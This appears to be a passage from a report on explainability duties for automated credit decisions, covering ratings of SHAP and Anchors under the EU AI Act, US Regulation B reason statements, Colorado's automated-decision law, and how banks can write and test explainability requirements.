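The overall score is the unweighted average of the group scores. A method must also suit the provision to qualify. Article 86 concerns a single decision that has already been made, so a method that only describes a model's average behaviour does not qualify.

SHAP ranks first for Article 86, with a score of 0.80. Anchors ranks second. It looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the same result. For the refused applicant, it might produce "If card debt is over $8,000 and employment is under two years, the model refuses." Both scores in the table are recalculated from the published ratings.

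| Property or group | λ | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| No false negatives | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stability | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Faithfulness score | | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.00 | (0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.70 |
| Robustness score | | (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.80 | (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33 |
| Complexity score | | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 |
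| Overall | | **0.80** | **0.68** |

Anchors has the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues mark as mandatory, yet it ranks second. Its short rules earn full marks for sparsity, which offsets the instability in the average. A legal duty does not usually allow this kind of offset. A bank that gave two nearly identical applicants quite different reasons could not defend itself by showing that both explanations were short. If a rating below 3 on any mandatory property disqualified a method, only SHAP and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build sets of rules, would remain.

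The order below SHAP is also fragile. By the same formula, RuleSHAP and two other methods, including the counterfactual method DiCE, tie at 0.67. If Anchors had a 4 for sparsity instead of a 5, it would score 0.61 and drop to fifth. Sovrano and colleagues found that the rankings held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which are the least certain part of the calculation.

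ChatGPT drafted those ratings. Sovrano and colleagues then checked them against the research literature and changed every one, so the final numbers are their own judgement. The larger problem is that nobody measured these properties on a common set of models, because no general measure works for every method. The ratings only compare the ten methods, so SHAP's score of 0.80 doesn't mean it meets 80% of the law's requirements. Sovrano and colleagues warn against treating any score as proof of compliance.

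SHAP's ratings are open to challenge too. Its two fives for faithfulness assume exact SHAP values, but software often estimates them for a large model. Günther and colleagues also proved in 2025 that even exact values can reveal nothing about how a complex model treats other people. The values can still be faithful, but Article 86 is supposed to help the applicant contest the decision, and none of the five properties measures whether she learns enough to do that.

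The rating for stability conflicts more directly with the evidence. Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP a 4 partly because its values are usually stable "for a fixed model and input", but their definition of stability is about similar inputs. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP values of age for a heart patient and the 50 most similar patients. Some values were positive and others negative, even among people of nearly the same age.

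The ranking depends on how often SHAP is unstable, which that example doesn't show. If SHAP got a 1 for stability, it would score 0.67, and Anchors would come first.

SHAP also scores highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 and Annex IV (0.76). Sovrano and colleagues suggest keeping SHAP results in the technical file and showing users simpler rules or decision trees. This could make the bank's letter easier to read, but the applicant would receive a simplified version of an explanation that may itself be an estimate. Someone would have to check that both steps had preserved the main factors in the bank's decision.

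The scores don't cover models that people can read directly, except where these serve to explain a black box. They can therefore help a bank choose an explanation method for its network, but not determine whether a scorecard would have met the Act's requirements more easily.

### Explanation cards under the Act

Explanation cards don't depend on finding the best method. Günther and colleagues suggest in a legal analysis that the cards could serve two of the Act's provisions.

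Under Article 13, the provider would supply cards to the deployer. In the medical example, the deployer is the doctor, and the card helps the doctor interpret the output. The card also discloses the explanation's limits, which fits the article's concern with what a system can and cannot do. The system's ability to produce such cards would count more towards compliance than any single card.

The deployer could use the card to write its own explanation under Article 86. The supplier's software would calculate that the advice to save more stays valid only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and the bank would include this condition in its letter. This would help when a bank has to explain a calculation made with someone else's model.

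The claims are rightly cautious, with "could help" and "might" throughout. No authority has accepted a card as meeting either article. The Act does not require a card, so a supplier has little reason to pay for the extra analysis unless a customer or the transparency standard requires it. A supplier might also prefer not to find out whether its explanations are unstable, because it would have to report any instability on the card.

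The loan card also has a slightly different focus from Article 86. Most of it is about what will happen if the applicant reapplies, while the article is about the decision already taken and the system's role in it. The card describes that role in its opening words, "An automated system has denied your loan application". A bank whose loan officers review every score would have to rewrite that sentence and explain how much the officer relied on the system.

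## Reasons for refusal in US credit law and explanation rules for banks

In the United States, the bank would have to give the refused applicant a statement of specific reasons. This duty is narrower and much older than the EU's rights to an explanation. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending and has required these statements since it was amended in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the details. Its notice rules do not use the word "explainability" or require the bank to tell her how its model works.

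The duty applies to any "adverse action", whether a person or a machine made the decision. Adverse actions include refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The bank has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the bank can either give the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the bank has 30 days to answer.

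### What counts as a reason

Under Regulation B, a bank's statement of reasons for refusing credit "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". It is not enough for the bank to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or to cite its internal standards, so a letter that only repeats the model's output does not comply.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank can't leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against her, the letter has to list it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

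The commentary requires much less in other respects. The bank doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also covers decisions made partly by software and partly by people, which cause many problems under the GDPR. If the applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons given must come from the score. If she passes but a loan officer then refuses her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses her, they must come from both.

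### Working out reasons from a scorecard

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons, but the commentary describes two acceptable ones. In both, the bank reports the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below a group's average for that factor. The group can be everyone who applied, or only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 200 and the bank's scorecard has five factors.

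| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 55 | +5 | 62 | −2 |
| Card debt | 20 | 45 | −25 | 48 | −28 |
| Time in job | 15 | 35 | −20 | 30 | −15 |
| Income | 35 | 40 | −5 | 52 | −17 |
| Time at address | 25 | 27 | −2 | 28 | −3 |
| Total | 155 | 202 | −47 | 220 | −65 |

Card debt is the first reason under both methods. The second is her time in the job under one method and her income under the other, so the reasons in a two-reason letter depend on the comparison group, as with the two-input formula. A four-reason letter would list the same reasons under both methods, in a different order. But the fourth would be her time at her address, which lowered her score by only two or three points and is hardly a principal reason.

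For a scorecard, this subtraction gives the same numbers as SHAP with the same comparison group and random filling. An auditor with the scorecard and the averages could check a letter in a couple of minutes. None of the EU texts specifies a method this closely, although the lender can still choose the comparison group that produces the less awkward letter.

### What changes with a complex model

A neural network doesn't award points for separate factors, so the bank can't do the subtraction that the commentary's two methods require. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar", but for a network those two methods give no results to compare with. The bank will probably use SHAP or a similar method.

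The accuracy rule does exclude one way SHAP can mislead. In the earlier example with matched filling, SHAP ranked the applicant's district as the second most important factor, although the formula never used it. A bank couldn't give the district as a reason in its letter, because the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored.

The main reason for a refusal can also depend on whether the bank groups related inputs. A network might have three inputs about credit cards, such as the balance, the share of the limit used and the number of cards. If SHAP gives each of them minus 12 and gives employment history minus 20, employment history is the main reason. If the bank first adds the three card scores together, they come to minus 36 and card debt is the main reason. The commentary has no rule about grouping, presumably because a scorecard with a handful of factors rarely needs one.

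Regulation B has ten sample forms, and the first four are for telling people about an adverse action, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the federal rules. Some contain a checklist of common reasons. A lender may use the checklist, but ticking the closest item doesn't comply with the rules if the lender used a different factor. It should add the real reason to the form. This matters more when a model uses unusual data, such as the pattern of someone's card purchases, because a standard checklist is unlikely to include it.

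### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. The CFPB's position was that the law applies to all credit decisions, whatever technology the lender uses, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. Lenders therefore could not use complex algorithms if this prevented them from giving accurate reasons.

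The CFPB took an even stricter position in a footnote, which said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Read literally, this comes close to Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes. But the CFPB didn't specify what would count as validation, and Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason to check an explanation against. A cautious lender could have concluded that it had to give up its neural network, while a bolder one could have replied that exact SHAP values are accurate by their own definition.

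A second circular, 2023-03, addressed the sample forms in September 2023. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of their purchases, for instance, a general reference to purchasing history would probably be too vague. The lender would have to give more detail about the purchases that counted against the customer.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as part of a withdrawal of 67 guidance documents. This had limited effect because the 2022 circular mostly quoted the Act, the regulation and the commentary, which the withdrawal left in place. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, but the changes described in Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for particular groups.

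A lender must therefore still name the factors that mattered most, accurately and within the deadline. A lender that argued its network was too complicated for this would need to find an exception in the Act or the regulation, and the CFPB found none in 2022. But lenders no longer have official guidance that complexity is no excuse or that they must validate post-hoc explanations. The risk of skipping validation is now harder to judge, because a court could still reach the CFPB's 2022 view even though there is no current federal guidance to that effect.

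### Whether the narrower duty works

According to the 2022 circular, Congress and the courts expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. They also expected the notices to help applicants improve their credit and correct decisions based on wrong information. Congress hoped, too, that the notices would make lenders compete harder. The CFPB supported this account with a 1976 Senate report and two appeal court decisions, from 1983 and 2004. These sources are good evidence of the law's purpose, but they don't measure what applicants did after reading a notice or how often the stated reasons were right.

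A short list of reasons probably helps most with correcting mistakes. If the letter lists "card debt" and the applicant has hardly any, she knows what to check. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate federal law, also helps by requiring the bank to disclose that it relied on outside information such as a credit report. The bank can't substitute that disclosure for its reasons, so if it refused her because of overdue debts in the report, it must give overdue debts as a reason.

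The notice is much weaker as advice. She can't tell from "card debt" how much to pay off, and since the bank doesn't have to say how a factor counted, it could give "number of credit cards" as a reason without making clear whether she has too many or too few. A counterfactual would help her more, but Regulation B doesn't require one.

The effect on discrimination is the hardest to judge. The mortgage lender in Morley and colleagues' example, which cited income to hide its real reason, would break the rule against leaving out a principal factor. But the applicant couldn't tell this from the letter, and detecting it would require access to the lender's records or a comparison of many decisions. The duty may still deter lenders who expect an examiner to look.

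There is some evidence that the reasons lenders give for refusals can be inaccurate when they use complex models. Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had often seen explanation methods disagree. This suggests that two careful lenders using the same model could send the same applicant different reasons. The interviews weren't about refusal notices, however, so they don't show how many notices are wrong.

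Compliance with Regulation B is testable mainly because the regulation requires lenders to explain less. An examiner can check a letter against a scorecard because the law settles the audience and the kind of content, and narrows the choice of method. The letter doesn't have to cover how the model works, what the applicant should change or whether the factors were fair. When the lender uses a neural network, the applicant still doesn't get this information, and the examiner loses much of the certainty that justified leaving it out.

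### Colorado's law on automated decisions

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the old one's duties to manage risks and assess impacts, and relies instead on notices and individual rights. It covers lending as well as jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services.

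Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to give her a "plain language description" of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also tell her how to request more information, including the system's name, version number and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can ask for incorrect data to be corrected, and for a human to review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

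The Act's list doesn't mention reasons. A bank could perhaps comply with it by telling an applicant that its system produced a score of 540 and that a loan officer relied on that score. The legislature left the details to the state's attorney general, whose department published a draft in August 2026 with language close to Regulation B's. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the principal reasons "with specificity". Citing internal standards would again be insufficient, but "credit score and length of employment" would be enough.

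| | Regulation B | Colorado's Act | Colorado's draft rules, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Specific principal reasons | Not mentioned | Specific principal reasons |
| Role of the system | Not required | Plain-language description | The same, plus the role of any human reviewers |
| Inferences about the person | No separate rule | Not mentioned | Identify the inference and the data behind it |
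| Sources of data | Not required | On request | On request, with each source named |
| Model the lender can't explain | No exception | Not mentioned | Does not comply |
| Human review | Not required | If commercially reasonable | The same |

The rule in the second-to-last row revives the position the CFPB withdrew. Under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for its system's influence on the decision. The draft also goes further than Regulation B on inferences. If an employer's system inferred an applicant's social class from her work history and address, the employer would have to tell her so.

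A refused borrower would benefit less from these rules than a refused tenant or job applicant. A lender that already sends a federal notice need not send a second one. Under the August draft, it would only have to add instructions for getting more information and an explanation of the borrower's rights. The draft does not list a description of the system's role among these additions. The rule about models that nobody can explain would therefore matter most where no federal notice is due. One of the draft's examples is a bank that sends an overdue card debt to collections because software predicted that the customer wouldn't pay.

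The version number could help her because it identifies which model produced her refusal, even if the supplier has since updated it. The Act also requires deployers to keep for three years the records needed to demonstrate compliance, and developers to give deployers the information they need for their notices.

Businesses object to several parts of the draft, including a presumption in the revised version the department issued on 6 October. An output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation, because a loan officer may reach the same conclusion independently. An officer may do so, but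 an applicant cannot prove what the officer was thinking, and the bank has the file. The revised draft lets the bank rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw also objects to naming every source of data, including the sources a data broker uses, and to giving people their scores on request, which might let someone work out how a model operates. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, says parts of the August draft exceed the department's powers. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

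Colorado's Act was still due to start on 1 January 2027 when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compared it, on 20 November, with new Californian rules that begin the same day. California's rules apply only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement, so they would not cover a refusal that a loan officer had genuinely reviewed. Colorado's Act would still cover that refusal if the score made a difference.

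Enforcement is less certain. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the attorney general agreed to a court order that also covers the law replacing it. The order bars him from acting on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days afterwards. This suspension was still in force in early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The attorney general has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Only he can enforce the Act, since it gives individuals no right to sue. A Colorado applicant could therefore receive a poor notice in January and have no remedy under the new law, though she would keep her rights under federal law.

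### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to rely on them. The explanations they look for are meant for the bank's managers, its internal reviewers and the supervisors themselves, rather than for applicants who were refused credit.

In September 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published *Managing explanations*, by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and colleagues. The paper defines explainability as the extent to which a human can be given an explanation of a model's output. It found that few national authorities had specific guidance on model risk, and that much of this guidance doesn't mention explainability. The idea is implicit in rules about documenting, validating and monitoring models, which would be hard to meet with a complex neural network. The paper also warns that existing explanation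 techniques can be inaccurate and unstable.

They propose accepting a trade-off in which a bank could use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. If a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could restrict it to certain types of risk or set a minimum capital requirement that applies regardless of the model's results.

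US supervisors had allowed something similar long before. For more than a decade, their main text was guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Under it, banks should show that a model is conceptually sound, compare its predictions with what happened, and have people who didn't build the model challenge it. The guidance doesn't define explainability. It allows a bank that buys a model and can't see the code to rely more on testing how the output responds to changed inputs, and on comparisons with other models.

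Canada's guideline on model risk, E-23, covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes it as a deadline for banks and insurers to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The guideline's requirements depend on each model's risk, so a bank should have to do more for a lending model than for one that sorts its post. In principle, this allows a bank to make up for a model that is hard to explain by monitoring it more closely.

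Substitutes like these suit a supervisor, who wants to know whether the bank's losses will stay within what it predicted, but they don't supply the reasons that a refusal letter must give. A bank could show that its network forecasts defaults well, test it every month and cap the loans it approves, and still breach Regulation B if it turned down even one applicant and couldn't name the factors responsible.

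## Writing and testing an explainability requirement in software

Whichever of these laws applies, someone has to turn it into requirements, which are instructions for the programmers who build the lending system. A functional requirement describes something the software must do, such as calculate a credit score. A non-functional requirement, or quality requirement, limits how the software does it, such as by requiring it to calculate the score within two seconds.

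Researchers began treating explainability as a quality requirement in 2019. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025), Köhl and colleagues had noticed that people who demanded explainability often hadn't said clearly what they meant. Chazette and Schneider took the same approach in 2020 and surveyed people about explanations in software. Participants expected explanations to improve their understanding and trust, but also worried that explanations would give them too much information and complicate the screens. A good requirement therefore has to both call for explanations and limit them.

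Köhl and colleagues proposed a template with blanks for the target group, the context and the aspect of the system that needs explaining. The bank could fill it in as "The lending system must be explainable for refused applicants, in the refusal letter, with respect to why the bank refused them." Chazette and colleagues later added an explainer, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the information. The explainer could be a branch employee, so under their definition the bank might comply by training its staff without changing its software.

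*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four such definitions and combines them into one. The combined definition adds a goal for the explanation and allows the system that explains to be separate from the system it explains. This suits a bank that buys its network from one company and its letter-writing software from another. None of the four earlier definitions of an explanation states that the information must be correct, and the paper proposes adding this.

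### Rewriting the requirement for the loan system

Suppose the bank's first attempt is "The lending system shall be explainable." A programmer can't build this because it doesn't describe any output, and a tester can't test it because no result would count as a failure. Köhl's template helps the programmer a little, but the tester still doesn't know how accurate the reasons must be or how to check them.

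Each row of the table adds one missing detail and can stand as a separate requirement. The wording and figures are examples, and another bank could reasonably choose different ones.

| Detail added | Requirement | Technical choice | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The system gives reasons to every applicant the bank refuses. | How the software identifies a refusal | Whether people offered a smaller or more expensive loan should get reasons too |
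| Trigger | The reasons appear in the refusal letter, without the applicant asking. | Whether the software can calculate them before the letter goes out | Whether she should have to ask |
| Content | The letter names up to four factors that lowered her score most, compared with applicants who just passed, and shows what the bank has on file for each. | How to calculate the factors for a neural network | Which comparison group to use, and whether to add advice |
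| Form | Each factor gets one sentence of at most 20 words, using only terms that customer services has approved. | How to turn the network's inputs into sentences | How much detail to give up for easier reading |
| Accuracy threshold | Giving the named factors the comparison group's average values raises her score more than doing the same to all her other factors. At most 5% of letters may fail this check. | How to change inputs without creating impossible applicants | How many misleading letters are acceptable |
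| Acceptance test | Before release, 59 randomly chosen letters all pass the accuracy check. At least 16 of 20 recent borrowers can say which factor counted most. | How many letters and readers to test | Who counts as a typical reader, and how many may misunderstand |

Suppose the applicant scores 540 and her letter names card debt and time in her job. To check the letter's accuracy, the tester changes those two values to the comparison group's averages in a copy of her application, and the network scores it 585. In a second copy, the tester keeps her values for those two factors and changes all the others to the group's averages, and the score is 560. The letter passes because changing the named factors raised the score by 45 points, while changing the others raised it by only 20.

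Suppose the letter had named her income and her time at her address. Replacing those two inputs raises her score to 552, while replacing all the others raises it to 592, so the letter fails the test. A simpler test, such as checking whether improving the listed inputs raises the score, would have passed this letter too.

Some refusals may have no short list of reasons that passes the test, because many small factors contributed to them. The bank needs a rule for these cases, such as having a loan officer review the application before the letter goes out.

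The sample of 59 follows from the 5% limit. If exactly 5% of all letters were faulty, the chance that 59 random ones would all pass would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A clean result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. With only 20 letters, that chance would be 36%. A statistician can calculate the sample size, but can't say whether the 5% limit is acceptable. Under that limit, a bank that refuses 10,000 people a year would be accepting up to 500 misleading letters.

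Research doesn't offer a standard accuracy measure that would settle the matter. In *A Review of Taxonomies of XAI Evaluation Methods*, Speith found that researchers had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable systems across 160 publications. The law makes some of the value judgements for the bank. In the United States, for example, Regulation B entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Somebody with authority over lending policy should make the remaining judgements.

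### What practitioners find difficult

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024), a University of Stuttgart study, interviewed people who build machine learning (ML) systems. After excluding two doctoral students with too little industry experience, the study had 14 participants from 11 companies, nine of them German.

The interviewees' definitions varied with their jobs and their audiences. An architect of self-driving systems wanted someone to be able to describe what happens inside the black box. A data engineer wanted to turn predictions into something user-friendly. Ten of the 14 had trouble communicating with people who lacked technical training, and one called this knowledge gap "the biggest gripe in the industry". Seven complained that there was no standard approach, and six found it hard to understand their own black-box models.

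Several interviewees used SHAP or LIME with technical colleagues, but the group had no standard method for end users. The content and form rows of the table have to fill this gap. Four interviewees said explainability was a legal requirement in their work, but that requirement had not produced a standard method.

The researchers found interviewees, most of them data scientists, through their own contacts and referrals. The counts show which problems came up in the interviews but can't be used to estimate how common those problems are in the industry. None of the interviewees worked for a bank, though one built explainable systems for insurers.

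Habiba also led the Daimler Truck study, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (RE stands for requirements engineering). This time the researchers watched eight practitioners think aloud as they collected, wrote and checked explainability requirements for a real driver-assistance feature. At each stage the practitioners split into three groups, each using a different established technique.

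Early on, participants who brainstormed drifted away from explainability towards performance and safety, which were more familiar and easier to measure. Those who wrote requirements in structured sentences confused explainability with fairness and accountability, and weren't sure how to make any of them measurable. At the checking stage, participants often discussed whether a sentence was clear instead of whether the explanation would help anyone. Those checking legal compliance had no lawyer with them and struggled with abstract legal terms.

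The vagueness accumulated because people who inherited a requirement without an acceptance test had nothing to check it against. That is a good reason to write the last row of the table at the same time as the first. The findings are preliminary, and with only two or three people using each technique, they can't show which works best. No truck drivers took part, so the participants had to guess what drivers would want to know.

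### When people cannot say what they need

Asking the recipients doesn't always solve the problem. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following a team in Norway whose software estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They interviewed the developers eight times, observed ten of their meetings, and spent 73 hours with clinicians at a hospital, where three clinicians tested the software on nine infants.

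The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. So the developers gave them predictions with no explanation and waited to see what they would ask.

The first infant prompted no questions, because the software and the clinicians agreed. For the second, the software estimated the risk at 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video. The developers later watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same thing. The developers then added a graph showing the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that a clinician could replay the moments with the highest predicted risk and judge them herself.

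The software predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy for the eighth infant, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The developers had expected to need methods like SHAP and LIME. Their graph doesn't show why the model rated any stretch as risky, so it would fit several of the official definitions poorly. It was useful because the clinicians could compare the model's judgement with their own. Sporsem and colleagues call this kind of requirement an "evaluative requirement".

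The clinicians used the graph and said it helped them decide when to trust a prediction. The study doesn't show that their trust was justified or that their decisions improved. There was only one serious disagreement, and the hospital let the team reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment.

Other clinicians have been able to describe what they need. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) drew design recommendations from group interviews with seven intensive care clinicians. In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine asked to see the variables behind a prediction. Perhaps these clinicians found it easier to describe their needs because much of their work already involves named measurements, such as blood pressure. By contrast, one of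 the Norwegian clinicians described her assessments as a "gut feeling".

A refused applicant can't compare the network's output with a professional judgement of her own, but she knows her own finances. The letter therefore prints what the bank has on file next to each factor so that she can check it. To find out what else applicants need from the letter, the bank could show drafts to people who were recently refused loans and note what they ask.

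### A guideline for writing the requirement

Once the bank knows what applicants need, someone has to write it down properly. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) developed a guideline for this in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They collected properties of good requirements from eight sources, confirmed many of them in interviews with three developers, and had 20 people with experience of software requirements rate 21 of the properties in a survey.

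The guideline lists ten properties of a good requirement, including unambiguity, completeness, verifiability (objective criteria or tests exist for it) and singularity (it covers only one thing). Singularity is why it makes sense to keep the rows of the loan table separate, and a strict reader would split some further.

Survey participants often put correctness among the five most important properties, but the guideline leaves it out because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what its users need. The guideline omits suitability for the audience for the same reason. For example, the requirement "The letter shall list every parameter of the network in ascending order" is clear, singular and easy to test, but no applicant would want such a letter.

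Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to draft a requirement, score it against the guideline and suggest improvements. They evaluated the tool in two small studies.

| | Timed task | Online rating |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 practitioners | 18 developers |
| What they did | Wrote three requirements by hand, then three with the tool | Compared 18 pairs of requirements from the timed task |
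| Main result | Average time fell from 1:51 to 1:25 minutes, or 23.5% (p = 0.049) | No significant difference in how easy the requirements would be to implement (p = 0.351) or how well written they were (p = 0.802) |

Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saving may come from practice, because everyone wrote by hand first. The ratings don't prove that the two versions were equally good, because 18 people could easily miss a modest difference. Participants also had the guideline when they wrote by hand, so the studies tested the tool but not whether the guideline itself helps.

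One of the tool's worst-rated requirements was for explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand". It suggested tooltips and clearer error messages, but didn't specify which parts of the app were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check them. A newer language model might well have detected these gaps, but someone would still have to tell it what had confused the user.

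Even then, that person may have been asking the wrong question. Obaidi and colleagues point out that people tend to say yes when asked if they want an explanation, because they aren't thinking about the drawbacks. The bank would learn more from watching people use a letter than from asking whether they would like a longer one.

### Testing correctness and effectiveness

The bank's letters could meet a specification and still not help anyone. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner, 2025) distinguishes tests of correctness, which show whether developers built a system to its specification, from tests of effectiveness, which show whether it works as intended in the real world. In the loan table, the accuracy check is a test of correctness. The check with 20 borrowers comes closer to a test of effectiveness, though it takes place before anyone uses the letters.

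The three wrote their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They reviewed research papers on the explainability or interpretability of recommendation systems, which suggest things like films or products. They chose these systems because many come with explanations, and they used research papers because, as CSET notes, developers don't always publish how they test their own products.

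The papers did not clearly distinguish explainability from interpretability. Narayanan and colleagues sorted the papers' descriptions of both into four kinds: those that relied on other principles, those that focused on how the system worked technically, those that gave the purpose as providing a rationale for recommendations, and those that named the outcome an explainable system should produce. The kind of description affects what has to be tested. A bank only has to show that SHAP is running if "explainable lending" means a network with SHAP attached, but it has to involve some applicants in the test if the term means that applicants can find mistakes in their files.

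The review identified five ways of evaluating explanations. Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, reports how many of the papers used each method, but gives no figure for one, which is marked with a dash. The loan examples are illustrations.

| Approach | Share of papers | What it might look like at the bank | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
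| Case study | 88% | Developers read a few letters and judge whether the reasons look sensible | Correctness |
| Comparative evaluation | 63% | Developers compare SHAP's results with another method's | Correctness |
| Parameter tuning | – | Developers change SHAP's settings and see whether the reasons change | Correctness |
| Survey | 19% | Borrowers read a letter and answer questions about it | Effectiveness |
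| Operational evaluation | 4% | The bank sends real letters and counts how many errors applicants get corrected | Effectiveness |

Many papers used more than one approach, so the shares add up to more than 100%. At most 23% used a survey, an operational evaluation, or both, which are the approaches that could show whether explanations help people.

This pattern may not hold for lending, since a poor explanation of a film recommendation does little harm and researchers may see less need to test it. CSET calls for more work on whether the results apply to other fields and how much research practice influences developers. Some researchers do test explanations of recommendations with users. Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues surveyed 124 papers that evaluated such explanations in *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024). Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein later observed, in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive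 Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, that researchers who build explanation methods and researchers who study users tend to evaluate different things. The bank would need to run both kinds of test on the same letter.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had words in their titles or abstracts suggesting tests with people, such as "user evaluation". The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had run such a test.

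The true share is probably higher, because a paper that tested its explanations on people but didn't use one of the chosen phrases in its title or abstract would have counted as untested. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the figure only to 7%. An earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users, close to the 19% for surveys in the CSET review. About one in five is therefore a safer estimate than fewer than 1%, at least for prominent research.

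Their observations about test quality may be more useful to the bank. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students in place of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Many only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable. A borrower can answer yes to that and still misunderstand her letter, so the acceptance test in the loan table uses a question with a right answer.

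*What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied AI to a practical task, used a post-hoc explanation method and called the result explainable or interpretable. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations. Mainali and Weber counted any scientific experiment as an evaluation, including one without users. In 119 papers, the researchers ran SHAP, LIME or both and did nothing further.

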